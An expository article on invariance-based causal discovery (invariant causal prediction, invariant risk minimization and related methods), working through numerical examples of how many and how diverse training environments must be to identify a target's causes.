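# How many training environments it takes for invariance to identify causal structure

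## How can comparing environments reveal what causes what?

Causal discovery is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers from data which variables influence which others. Correlation alone is a poor guide, because two variables can move together when one causes the other or when a third drives both. A randomized experiment would usually show which is the case, but many experiments are impossible or too expensive. Another approach is to use invariance. When circumstances change, the relation between an effect and its causes tends to stay the same, while many other correlations shift. Data from several different circumstances can therefore contain information about causes that data from a single one lack.

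A common illustration is an image classifier that tells cows from camels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine two collections of photographs from different countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. A green background predicts "cow" well in both, but the small difference in how strongly it does so is evidence that the background has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow. The number of collections a learner needs before such evidence is decisive, and how they must differ, depend on what the learner is trying to find and which assumptions we accept.

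### Models, interventions and environments

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and, in most applications, independent random noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame if it is on the grill. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph. A variable's parents are its direct causes, so the parents of the flame are the gas level and the igniter. A variable's descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through others, so the flame has one descendant, how well done the meat is. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables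 the model includes. If the model left out the gas level, the knob setting would be a parent of the flame.

An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the rest alone. For example, somebody who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match can set the flame to "low" regardless of the knob and the igniter. If the knob was on high, the meat now comes out rare instead of well done, but the gas level stays high. The intervention affects the flame's descendants but not its causes. Milder interventions change only a variable's noise and keep its dependence on its causes.

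An environment is one setting that supplies data. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the examples of ten countries and successive blocks of time in economic records. Formally, each environment is the same structural causal model under a different intervention, but the intervention need not be deliberate, and nobody has to know which equations changed. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) says that the differences between datasets mimic an outside intervention "without actually performing it". Bühlmann requires that a change of environment not act directly on the target, the variable Y that the learner predicts, and not alter the mechanism by which the other variables produce Y. Ideally, it changes the distribution of those other variables, since otherwise there is nothing to compare.

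### What it means for a relation to be invariant

Suppose two restaurant kitchens have the same model of grill, and the target is how well done the meat is. In the careful kitchen the gas is always connected, but in the careless one somebody often forgets to connect it. Given the flame and whether the meat is on the grill, doneness follows the same rule in both kitchens. A knob set to high, however, goes with well-done steak in the careful kitchen and quite often with raw steak in the careless one. Diners' complaints, a descendant of doneness, are also an unreliable predictor if one restaurant has fussier customers.

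Formally, a set S of variables, written X_S, is invariant if Y is independent of the environment label E given X_S. This means that once the values of X_S are known, knowing which environment an observation came from does not improve the prediction of Y. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, and Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, both use this criterion. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) points out that the experimenter picks the environment, so E has no probability distribution and cannot strictly be independent of anything. Requiring the distribution of Y given X_S to be the same in every environment avoids this problem. Patel adds that environments can be compared only at values of X_S that occur in all of them. If the careless kitchen never uses a high flame, its records cannot show what a high flame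 would do there.

The parents of Y always form an invariant set, provided no environment changes the mechanism of Y. The proof, which Bühlmann calls trivial, is that the distribution of Y given its parents depends on the equation for Y and the noise in that equation, and neither changes. The economist Trygve Haavelmo had this idea in 1943. Inferring causes from invariance is much more recent, and it is harder because other sets may also be invariant. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced the first method for doing this, invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tests every set of variables for invariance and reports the variables that all accepted sets share.

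### Two environments, worked in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. It has three equations:

- X1 = noise of variance s
- Y = X1 + noise of variance s
- X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

So X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 is a descendant of Y. There are two environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20. Suppose a learner has unlimited data from each and predicts Y by least squares. All the variables have mean zero, so in a regression on a single predictor, the coefficient is the predictor's covariance with Y divided by the predictor's variance.

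For X1 alone, the covariance with Y and the variance are both s, so the coefficient is 1 whatever s is. For X2 alone, the coefficient depends on s. Y is the sum of two independent parts, each with variance s, so its variance is 2s. X2 therefore has variance 2s + 1 and covariance 2s with Y, which gives a coefficient of 2s/(2s + 1). When both predictors are used, they serve as two noisy readings of Y, with noise variance s for X1 and 1 for X2. The best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its noise variance. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 1/(s + 1) on X1 and s/(s + 1) on X2.

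| Predictors | Coefficients, s = 10 | Coefficients, s = 20 | Mean squared error, s = 10 and s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X1 alone keeps the same coefficient in both environments. Ordinary training does not select it because it is by far the least accurate of the three in each. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes average error over the pooled data, would put a weight of 0.0625 on X1 and 0.9375 on X2 if the two environments contributed equally. This pooled rule does badly when something disturbs X2. In a new environment with s = 10 but noise of variance 100 in X2, its mean squared error is about 88, while that of the rule using X1 alone is still 10. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider fixing X2 at one million, and more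 extreme values can make the error of any rule that gives weight to X2 arbitrarily large.

### Invariance of the mean, and of the whole distribution

In the example, the average of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments, but the noise around that average has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. So {X1} passes a weak test, which checks for the same conditional mean of Y, but fails the strong one in the definition above, which checks for the same conditional distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues make this point against ICP, which compares the distributions of the prediction errors and would reject the true cause here. Their own method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), trains a representation of the data on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. With squared error, this requires the mean of Y given the representation to be the same in every environment.

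Whether the weak or strong test is better depends on what stays fixed across environments. If the whole mechanism of Y is constant, including its noise, the strong test rejects more wrong sets. For example, the empty set, which uses no predictors, passes the weak test because Y averages zero in both environments, but it fails the strong test because the variance of Y doubles from 20 to 40. A learner that relies on the weak test therefore needs another reason to prefer X1 to no predictors, usually predictive accuracy. However, noise levels do vary in real data, and when they do, the strong test rejects every set in this example, including the correct one.

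Some tests are intermediate in strength. Much recent statistical work uses the mean, including *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023). In *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, Fu and Jiang (2026) object that a variable may have almost no effect on the average outcome but a large one in the tails, so they look for a chosen quantile that stays fixed instead. The same data can be invariant at one quantile but not another. If all the noise in the worked example is Gaussian, the median of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments, while the 90th percentile lies 4.1 above X1 in one and 5.7 above it in the other. Hidden variables are a separate problem. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) notes that even the true causal relation can fail the strong test when an unobserved factor influences both the causes and Y.

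### Why a hundred copies count as one

With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so every set of variables passes the invariance test. Peters and colleagues show this for Gaussian data, where any subset of the candidates, paired with its own regression coefficients, satisfies the invariance requirement. No variable is common to all these subsets, so ICP makes no causal claim. Fan and colleagues similarly prove that for any linear rule that gives weight to a non-causal variable, there is a distribution that respects the true causal relation but in which that rule is the best predictor.

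The worked example makes the ambiguity concrete. Suppose only the data with s = 10 exist, and all the noise is Gaussian. A model with every arrow reversed fits them perfectly: X2 is pure noise of variance 21, Y is 0.952 times X2 plus noise, and X1 is half of Y plus noise. No amount of data from this environment can tell the two models apart. The environment with s = 20 can. Under the reversed model the coefficient that produces Y would have to move from 0.952 to 0.976, whereas under the true one it stays at 1. (A single dataset can reveal direction by other means. Peters and colleagues list non-Gaussian noise, nonlinear relations and equal noise variances among them, but the invariance test uses none of these.)

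A hundred copies of one environment therefore count as one, because every comparison between copies comes out equal for every set of variables, right or wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that, for this reason, splitting a large dataset into two random halves gains nothing. Copies do add observations, which reduces sampling error. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) compares the benefits of varied environments and additional data in a simulation. Three environments of 25 observations each, one of them very unlike the others, improved recovery of the invariant variables far more than two identical environments of 50 each, despite the smaller total. In some settings, the method did succeed on identical environments once the samples were large, so it must also use something other than the comparison between environments.

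The environments also have to differ in the right places. Suppose we change the worked example so that the noise in Y always has variance 10, and two environments differ only in the variance of X1, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. {X1} passes the strong test, and {X2} fails because its coefficient moves from 0.952 to 0.968. But {X1, X2} also passes. Its coefficients are 0.091 and 0.909 in both environments, because the steps from X1 to Y and from Y to X2 are unchanged. Adding environments where X1 has variance 30, 40 or 4,000 would not rule out either set. Adding a single environment where the noise in X2 has variance 4 instead of 1 would leave only {X1}, because the best coefficients for the pair become 0.286 and 0.714 there. Two environments would have been enough if they had differed in both the variance of X1 and the noise in X2. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment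 Data* (2025) reports similar synthetic cases, where two environments leave two candidate sets and a third leaves one.

This is the distinction between the number of environments and their diversity, meaning how far they differ in ways that rule out wrong answers. Fan and colleagues state diversity as a condition for linear models. For every set that includes a variable correlated with the noise in Y, the best regression on that set must differ between at least two environments. Patel splits diversity into two requirements, either of which can hold without the other. Across the environments, invariance must fail for every set that contains a descendant of Y, and it must fail for every set that omits a parent. The altered example with only X1 varying meets the requirement about parents but not the one about descendants. Patel proves that when both requirements hold, the invariant sets are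 exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendant, and the parents are the smallest such set.

Peters and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, adding an environment never shrinks the set of causes ICP can identify, but pooling environments can shrink it. A new environment may not enlarge the set, though.

### What a learner might have to recover

"Finding the causal structure" can mean several things, and the number of environments depends on which of them is the goal.

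The narrowest causal goal is to find the parents of one target variable, Y. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is designed to find them, and anyone who wants to know which variables to change in order to change Y needs them.

A second goal is to predict Y without spurious features, which are features whose relation to Y changes between environments. Such a predictor may use variables that are not causes of Y. For example, *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) points out that a predictor should use a noisy measurement of Y, even though the measurement is an effect of Y, as long as the instrument works identically in every environment. Kühne and colleagues study the best set of this kind, which *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) calls the stable blanket. It consists of the parents of Y, the direct effects of Y that no intervention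 reaches, and the other parents of those effects. They prove that a predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as accurate in every environment as one based on the parents of Y. Patel's theorem excludes all descendants of Y only because it assumes environments that disturb every one of them.

Kühne and colleagues also tried this on a physical device, a tunnel with a colored light source and light sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a yes-or-no quantity computed from one of the sensors. Their method used three training environments and no causal graph, and it selected the settings of the light source and two sensors at the middle position. Those sensors do not cause the target, so selecting them would be a mistake if the goal were to find the target's parents. But they probably share a hidden influence with the target, such as background lighting, and including them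 gave smaller errors than using the light settings alone.

The most ambitious goal is to recover the whole causal graph, meaning every arrow among all the variables. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) calls a graph identifiable if the distributions observed in the environments determine it uniquely. Arjovsky and colleagues doubt that machine learning often needs the whole graph. In a photograph, for example, it is unclear what a causal graph over pixels would mean.

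For any of these goals, we can ask whether a learner is forced to recover the structure or merely happens to. A learner is forced to if every learner that meets a stated criterion on the observed environments must share the structure, regardless of architecture or luck. A learner that prefers simple rules might settle on X1 after seeing only environments that vary X1, but it was not forced to, because a learner that uses both X1 and X2 passes the same invariance test and predicts better. Once an environment disturbs X2, no learner that uses X2 can pass. The criterion matters as much as the environments do. In the original example, with s = 10 and s = 20, minimizing average error leads a learner to use X2, while requiring a stable conditional mean allows it to use X1 or no predictor at all. Also requiring it to predict as well as possible among the stable options leaves only X1.

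## When the candidate causes are observed, how many environments pick them out?

The theory of finding a target variable's parents is well developed, at least when the parents are among the measured variables. Suppose there are p measured candidates and no environment changes the equation for the target, Y. Two well-chosen environments can then be enough to identify Y's parents. In linear models, p + 1 environments are enough if one has no interventions and each of the others intervenes on a different candidate. Badly chosen environments may not be enough, however many there are.

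### The procedure and its guarantee

In full, the ICP procedure of Peters and colleagues works as follows:

1. List every subset of the p candidates, including the empty set. There are 2^p of them.
2. Test each subset for invariance, using a test that rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, for example 5%.
3. Report the variables that belong to every subset the test accepted. If it accepted none, report nothing.

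Two tests have been proposed for linear models. The first fits a regression to all environments but one, predicts Y in the remaining environment, and checks whether the errors are larger than expected by chance. The second is faster. It fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every environment.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, everything ICP reports is a parent. The proof is short. The parents form an invariant set, so the test accepts that set with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the parents are one of the sets that ICP intersects, and an intersection contains nothing that any of its sets lacks. Writing Ŝ for the output and S* for the parents:

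P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test accepts S*) ≥ 1 − α

As long as ICP accepts S*, mistakes on the other 2^p − 1 subsets don't affect the guarantee. Wrongly accepting a set can only shrink the intersection, and wrongly rejecting one still leaves the intersection inside S*. ICP therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests. But an empty output also satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't determine how many of the parents ICP will find.

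The number depends on which environments they are. With unlimited data, adding an environment never shrinks the identified set. A new environment can only rule out sets of variables, and intersecting fewer sets leaves at least as many variables.

### Eight subsets and four environments

A small example shows how the list shrinks. Let Y have two independent parents, X1 and X2, and one child, X3:

- X1 = noise
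- X2 = noise
- Y = X1 + X2 + noise
- X3 = Y + noise

All the noise is Gaussian, with variance 1 in environment A, which has no intervention. Environments B, C and D each raise the variance of one noise term to 4: X1's in B, X2's in C and X3's in D. The three candidates have eight subsets, and the table shows which environment first rules out each one when we add B, C and D to A in that order.

| Subset | Ruled out by | What differs from environment A |
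|---|---|---|
| empty set | B | variance of Y: 6 instead of 3 |
| {X2} | B | error variance: 5 instead of 2 |
| {X3} | B | coefficient: 0.857 instead of 0.75 |
| {X2, X3} | B | coefficient on X3: 0.833 instead of 0.667 |
| {X1} | C | error variance: 5 instead of 2 |
| {X1, X3} | C | coefficient on X3: 0.833 instead of 0.667 |
| {X1, X2, X3} | D | coefficient on X3: 0.2 instead of 0.5 |
| {X1, X2} | none | nothing |

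With A alone, all eight subsets pass and ICP reports nothing. Adding B leaves four subsets, all of which contain X1, so ICP reports X1. Adding C leaves {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X3}. Their intersection is {X1, X2}, so ICP has found both parents with three environments. Adding D removes the last wrong set but does not change the output. (The set {X2} fails in B even though X2 is a parent, because the extra variation in X1 ends up in the part of Y that X2 leaves unexplained. Patel makes the general point that invariance is a property of a set and not of its individual members.)

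The set that stays invariant until D is added matters to a learner that picks the invariant set that predicts Y most accurately, instead of intersecting all the invariant sets. This is closer to what machine learning systems do. With environments A, B and C, the learner has two sets to choose from. The parents alone give a mean squared error of 1. Adding the child, X3, reduces the error to 0.5, with a coefficient of 0.5 on each of the three variables, so the learner includes it. If the variance of the noise in X3 later rises to 100, the error of this rule rises to about 25, while the rule based on the parents still has an error of 1.

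The same learner would have done better with fewer environments. With only A and D, every set that contains X3 fails, and the most accurate of the other four sets is {X1, X2}. ICP reports no causes from these two environments, because the empty set passes. The two learners therefore need different environments, and we cannot predict which will succeed from the number of environments alone.

A single new environment can be enough for both learners if it disturbs enough variables. If one environment raised the noise variance of X1, X2 and X3 to 4, comparing it with A would rule out all seven wrong subsets. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a yes-or-no outcome, in which two environments shift both a parent and a child of Y. A model that uses both variables predicts the outcome better, but only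 the model that uses the parent alone is stable across the environments.

### Conditions that guarantee all the parents

Peters and colleagues prove that ICP recovers every parent in linear models with Gaussian noise under any of several conditions. One of these conditions uses p + 1 environments for p candidates. The first environment has no interventions, and each of the others has an intervention on just one candidate, a different one each time. The intervention can fix the candidate at a value other than its usual mean, or rescale or shift its noise.

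The proof shows why every candidate needs its own intervention. If a set omits a parent of Y, its regression gives at least one candidate the wrong coefficient. The error in predicting Y is then the noise in Y plus a weighted sum of candidates, where each weight is the true coefficient minus the fitted one. At least one of the candidates with nonzero weight does not affect any of the others. Intervening on that candidate alone changes its term in the error and leaves the other terms as they were, so the distribution of the error changes and the set fails the invariance test. We do not know in advance which candidate this is for a given set, but a separate intervention on each one covers every case.

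Another condition needs only two environments, provided the second disturbs the noise of every candidate at once. In the version Peters and colleagues analyze, each noise term in the second environment is multiplied by a random factor that varies from one observation to the next. They describe this as pooling all the interventional experiments into one dataset, so the second environment is a mixture of many interventions of different strengths. The proof relies on this mixture because Gaussian noise multiplied by a varying factor has heavier tails than any Gaussian, so the errors of a wrong set change shape between the two environments.

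A single intervention on one variable can also be enough. Call a parent the youngest if it does not affect any other parent, directly or through other variables. If all the other parents are direct causes of the youngest one, one ordinary environment and one intervention on the youngest parent identify all the parents. This holds with probability one when the model's coefficients and noise variances come from a continuous distribution, which excludes exact coincidences. Identifying the parents this way does not require knowing which one is the youngest or that the intervention was on it.

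For example, let X1 be pure noise, X2 = X1 + noise, and Y = X1 + X2 + noise, with all noise variances equal to 1. X2 is the youngest parent. Raising the variance of its noise to 4 changes the variance of Y from 6 to 9, which rules out the empty set. The error variance of the regression on X1 alone rises from 2 to 5, and the coefficient in the regression on X2 alone falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so only {X1, X2} passes. The method works because, when a regression omits X1, the coefficient on X2 includes part of the effect of X1, and the size of that part depends on how closely the two are correlated.

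If we raise the noise in X1 instead, the regression on X1 alone has a coefficient of 2 and an error variance of 2 in both environments, so {X1} passes and ICP returns only X1. Interventions on descendants of Y are even less useful for ICP, since they can only rule out those descendants. An intervention on a variable unrelated to all the others does not help.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The eight-subset example has three candidates, so the general result would require four environments, but ICP needed only three. In 2018 Bühlmann called such results "far from a complete understanding" of when the causes are identifiable, because the known cases involved disturbing essentially all the variables.

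Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, later found an exact formula for the output of ICP with unlimited data. It assumes no hidden variables and data that are faithful to the causal graph, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, never because effects happen to cancel. An ancestor of Y is a variable that affects Y directly or through others. ICP reports exactly those parents of Y that some environment acts on directly, or that are also parents of another ancestor of Y on which some environment acts. In the example with the youngest parent, acting on X2 reveals X2 by the first condition and X1 by the second.

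This formula depends on which variables behave differently across the environments, not on how many environments there are. Two environments can be enough to make all the variables differ. Kook and colleagues prove a related result for outcomes that are categories, counts or survival times. If faithfulness holds, intervening directly on each parent is enough to identify all of them.

### When effects cancel

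Peters and colleagues also construct a case in which three environments reveal nothing to ICP. With the variables renumbered, it has two parents, one of which affects the other:

- X1 = noise
- X2 = −X1 + noise
- Y = X1 + X2 + noise

The noise in X1 has the same distribution as the noise in X2. One environment has no intervention, one fixes X1 at 0, and one fixes X2 at 0. Without an intervention, X1 raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through X2, so Y is the noise in X2 plus Y's own noise. Fixing X1 at 0 leaves that sum unchanged. Fixing X2 at 0 makes Y the noise in X1 plus Y's own noise, so Y has the same distribution in all three environments.

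Y therefore has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes. So does {X1, X2}, but {X1} and {X2} each fail. The intersection is empty even though the interventions act on both parents. A learner that picks the most accurate invariant set would still find the parents here, because using them halves the error variance compared with the empty set if every noise term has variance 1.

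The cancellation depends on two coincidences. First, the interventions fix each variable at its usual mean, which the theorem on p + 1 environments rules out. Fixing X2 at 1 instead would move the mean of Y to 1 and eliminate the empty set. Fixing X1 at 1 would not help, because its direct and indirect effects on Y still add up to zero. Second, those effects are exactly equal and opposite. If the coefficient of X1 in the equation for X2 were −0.9 instead of −1, the variance of Y would be 2.01 without an intervention and 2 under either intervention. With unlimited data, we could detect the difference, but a real study might need hundreds of thousands of observations.

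Cancellation can also occur between environments. Suppose we drop environment A from the eight-subset example and compare only B and C. B raises the noise in one parent and C raises the noise in the other by the same amount, so the variance of Y is 6 in both. The empty set therefore passes, and ICP returns no parents. If C had raised the variance of X2 to 9 instead of 4, the variance of Y would be 6 in B and 11 in C, and ICP would have found both parents. Restoring A also lets ICP find them.

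Weaker invariance tests identify fewer causes. Peters and colleagues consider a single parent whose noise is multiplied by a random factor that changes the shape of the noise distribution but not its variance. A test that compares only coefficients and error variances accepts the empty set and so misses the parent, while a test that compares whole distributions rejects the empty set.

### The two parts of "diverse enough"

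The learners in the eight-subset example needed different environments because Patel has two diversity requirements, and each learner relies on a different one. Parent activation requires the environments to rule out every set that omits a parent of Y, and descendant activation requires them to rule out every set that contains a descendant of Y. Environments B and C provided parent activation, and D provided descendant activation.

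Parent activation and descendant activation are each useful alone. Under parent activation, every invariant set contains all the parents. The set of parents is itself invariant, so the intersection is exactly the parents, and ICP succeeds even if some invariant sets include children. Under descendant activation, no invariant set contains a descendant. Once the parents are known, variables that are not descendants add no information about Y, so no invariant set can predict Y better than the parents. A learner that picks the most accurate invariant set therefore predicts as well as it would from the parents, even if some invariant sets omit a parent.

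When both hold, the sets that remain are those in Patel's theorem, which contain all of Y's parents and none of its descendants. There is usually more than one. If the candidates include ten variables that are neither parents nor descendants of Y, each can be included or left out, so 2^10 = 1,024 invariant sets remain. No number of environments of the same kind can rule out any of them, because conditioning on such a variable as well as the parents does not change the distribution of Y.

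Patel also gives conditions that are easier to relate to an experiment. Parent activation holds if, for each parent, some environment changes that parent's distribution given the other parents, and the change does not cancel out before it reaches Y. This explains why the youngest parent is such a good target. In the earlier example, disturbing X2 changes both the distribution of X2 given X1 and that of X1 given X2, while disturbing X1 leaves the distribution of X2 given X1 unchanged. For descendant activation, some environment has to change a mechanism on a causal path from Y to each descendant.

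The condition that rules out cancellations can fail without fine-tuning. Suppose Y responds to its parents along an S-shaped curve. An environment that pushes one parent far enough puts Y on the flat part of the curve, where changes in the other parents barely affect it. Sets that omit those parents may then pass the invariance test. Patel notes that researchers cannot confirm from data that cancellations are absent, so they have to assume it.

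Simulations with five environments agree with the theorem. In models with eight candidates and three parents, the test accepted sets of the parents plus one harmless variable in 92% to 100% of cases. With 1,000 or more observations, it rejected every proper subset of the parents and every descendant tested alone. In a separate experiment, Patel weakened parent activation and then removed it. The overlap between ICP's output and the true parents, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 with weakened activation and to 0.03 with none. The output shrank toward the empty set rather than filling with wrong variables, as we would expect from the guarantee.

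### When environments act on too few variables

ICP can return an empty set even when the data contain a good deal of information about what affects Y. Suppose X1 affects X2, X2 affects Y, and the environments act only on X1. Both {X1} and {X2} are invariant, because either variable accounts for the environments' entire effect on Y. The two sets have no member in common, so ICP returns an empty set. But the environments do change Y, and the change must pass through these variables.

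Mogensen and colleagues' method, invariant ancestry search, uses this information. They call an invariant set minimal if it contains no smaller invariant set, and the method reports every variable that belongs to at least one minimal invariant set. In the chain above, {X1} and {X2} are both minimal, so the method reports both variables. If the chain had a hundred variables between the environment and Y, the method would report all hundred, and ICP would report none.

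With unlimited data, everything the method reports is an ancestor of Y. An ancestor need not be a parent, but it can generally be used to influence Y. If there are no hidden variables, the output also contains everything ICP reports and is an invariant set, so it can support stable predictions across the observed environments. The two methods agree exactly when ICP's output is invariant. With environments A and B of the eight-subset example, {X1} is invariant and both methods report only X1. Those two environments do not distinguish X2 from unmeasured noise in Y, so changing the method does not help.

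Mogensen and colleagues compared the two methods on randomly generated graphs with one ordinary environment and one with interventions. Invariant ancestry search often found more variables than the other method, especially in graphs with many variables and few interventions. When the interventions targeted every candidate, both methods returned exactly the parents.

The additional findings require a test that can reject sets that are not invariant. ICP's guarantee depends only on the test accepting the set of Y's parents. Invariant ancestry search takes a union of sets, so wrongly accepting one can add variables to the output that have no effect on Y. Its guarantee therefore holds only when there is enough data for the test to reject the sets that are not invariant.

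### When the coefficients change as well

So far the equation for Y has been the same in every environment. In practice, a cause may have a larger effect in one environment than in another, as when a risk factor for a disease does more harm in a country with poor health care. ICP then rejects the true parents, because their coefficients differ. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (Mey and Castro, 2024) shows that the parents can still be identified if the noise in Y keeps the same distribution. Its method, localized ICP, fits a separate regression in each environment and checks only whether the errors have the same distribution across environments. It then intersects the accepted sets, as ICP does.

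Suppose Y = bX1 + noise, where X1 and the noise each have variance 1, and b is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The variance of Y is 2 in the first environment and 5 in the second, so the empty set fails. Regressing Y on X1 leaves an error variance of 1 in both, so {X1} passes and localized ICP returns it. Ordinary ICP rejects both sets and returns nothing because b changes, even though that change is the only evidence in this example that X1 is a cause.

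Mey and Castro prove that two environments are enough for almost all values of the coefficients and noise variances. The exceptions have zero probability if the values come from a continuous distribution. For example, if b were 1 in one environment and −1 in the other, the variance of Y would be 2 in both and the empty set would pass. Coefficients that are exactly equal in the two environments also have zero probability, so the theorem does not show that two environments are enough in the setting for which Peters and colleagues designed ICP.

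They also compared the methods in simulations with six candidates and two parents. When the coefficients varied, ICP missed at least one parent in 97% of runs and localized ICP in 3%. Localized ICP selected a false parent in 7% of runs, against under 1% for ICP. They ran two other simulations with constant coefficients and 100 environments. When the distributions of the candidates varied across all 100, ICP missed a parent in 34% of runs and localized ICP in 24%. When 99 of the 100 environments followed the same distribution, these rates rose to 50% for ICP and 70% for localized ICP.

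### When something unmeasured also affects Y

Hidden variables cause more difficulty, because the true parents may no longer be invariant. Peters and colleagues show that every variable ICP returns is still an ancestor of Y if the data are faithful to the full graph, including the hidden variables. In one of their examples, X2 is the only measured parent of Y, but a hidden variable prevents {X2} from being invariant. The sets {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass the invariance test, so ICP returns their intersection, X1, which is an indirect cause of Y.

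A different test can recover the parents themselves, again from two environments. Suppose hidden variables affect both the candidates and Y, and the second environment adds independent random variation to every candidate without changing the hidden variables or the equation for Y. The test subtracts from Y the candidates' effect implied by a proposed set of coefficients. The difference has the same distribution in both environments if the coefficients are the true ones, but any others leave some of the added variation in it, which increases its variance in the second environment.

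Peters and colleagues use this to prove that the causal coefficients are identifiable in linear models, however many candidates there are, as long as the added variation is not confined to certain combinations of them. Ordinary regression cannot find these coefficients, because the hidden variables bias it in both environments. A learner has to search over possible coefficients instead, and the computation a direct search needs grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

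## How many environments are needed when the causal features are hidden in the data?

The methods so far assume that somebody has already measured the right variables, which isn't the case with photographs or text. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that the causal relations in a photograph hold between the objects photographed, and that the pixels only record those objects. A learner therefore has to construct the features as well as decide which of them are stable. In the simplest model of this problem, invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeds only if the number of environments, m, exceeds the number of spurious dimensions, d_s.

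### From choosing variables to learning a representation

No subset of pixels isolates the shape of an animal, because the same pixel shows a cow's flank in one photograph and grass in the next. ICP would therefore fail on images even if it could test every subset of pixels. A grayscale image of only 14 by 14 pixels has 196 candidate variables and about 10^59 subsets. Words have the same problem, since "cold" in a medical note may describe an illness or the weather. The stable features are functions of many pixels or words, and the learner has to find those functions.

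IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing R_e for the average error in environment e, the objective is:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimizes R_e(·∘Φ) in every training environment e

The constraint expresses invariance, and minimizing the total error rules out representations that satisfy it but are useless, such as a constant.

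This problem is hard to solve for a neural network, because checking the constraint means solving another optimization problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1. It lets Φ produce the prediction itself, multiplies that prediction by a number w fixed at 1, and penalizes any environment in which changing w would reduce the error:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

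In the two-environment example from the first section, X1 is the parent of Y and X2 is a descendant of Y. The best single coefficient on X2 for the pooled data is 0.968. This is slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second, so the derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty are 0.62 and −0.62. For X1 with coefficient 1, both derivatives are zero. But X1 predicts Y with a much larger error, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than X2's only when the penalty weight λ exceeds about 36. With a small λ, IRMv1 behaves like ordinary training (ERM).

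### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for the linear case. Y is a linear function of some hidden causal features plus noise. Other hidden features may be correlated with that noise in any way. The learner observes only a d-dimensional linear mixture of the two kinds, and finds a linear representation of rank r, meaning one that keeps r independent dimensions. If a single regression on this representation is optimal in every training environment, it is also optimal in every other environment, provided the training environments are in "linear general position". This condition excludes certain coincidences between environments and requires

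m > d − r + d/r

For d = 10 and r = 5, the right-hand side is 10 − 5 + 2 = 7, so the theorem requires eight environments.

Counting equations explains the formula. Each environment has a vector of covariances between the ten inputs and the prediction error. If the regression is optimal in that environment, its error is uncorrelated with the five dimensions that the representation keeps, so the vector must lie in the five dimensions that it discards. Five environments impose no restriction, because the learner can choose which five dimensions to discard. Every further environment adds five equations. Seven environments therefore give ten equations in the predictor's ten coefficients, and a wrong predictor may satisfy them. Eight environments give fifteen equations, which a wrong predictor could satisfy only by coincidence.

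Representations that keep more dimensions need fewer environments. With d = 10, a rank-1 representation needs 20 environments and a rank-10 representation needs two. A rank-10 representation discards nothing, though, so it can pass the invariance test only if the regression on all the inputs was already stable across environments.

The theorem assumes a representation of a given rank and does not show that minimizing the IRM objective produces one. It also gives no lower bound, so we cannot use it to predict what happens with seven environments or fewer. Arjovsky and colleagues call it pessimistic. Their synthetic experiments had 20 observed dimensions, ten of them causal, so the formula would require 13 environments. With only three, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than both ERM and ICP. The theorem covers only linear representations, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not find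 a nonlinear counterpart.

### A model with an exact threshold

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a lower bound on the number of environments for a specific classification model. The label Y is 1 or −1. The d_c invariant features are Gaussian with mean Y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment. The d_s spurious features have mean Y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which change with the environment e. The learner sees an invertible linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each environment.

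The label could be a cause or an effect of the invariant features, since both directions fit the same data. The goal is therefore to predict Y without spurious features, not to find the parents of Y. The best such predictor puts weights 2μ_c/σ_c² on the invariant features and zero on the rest.

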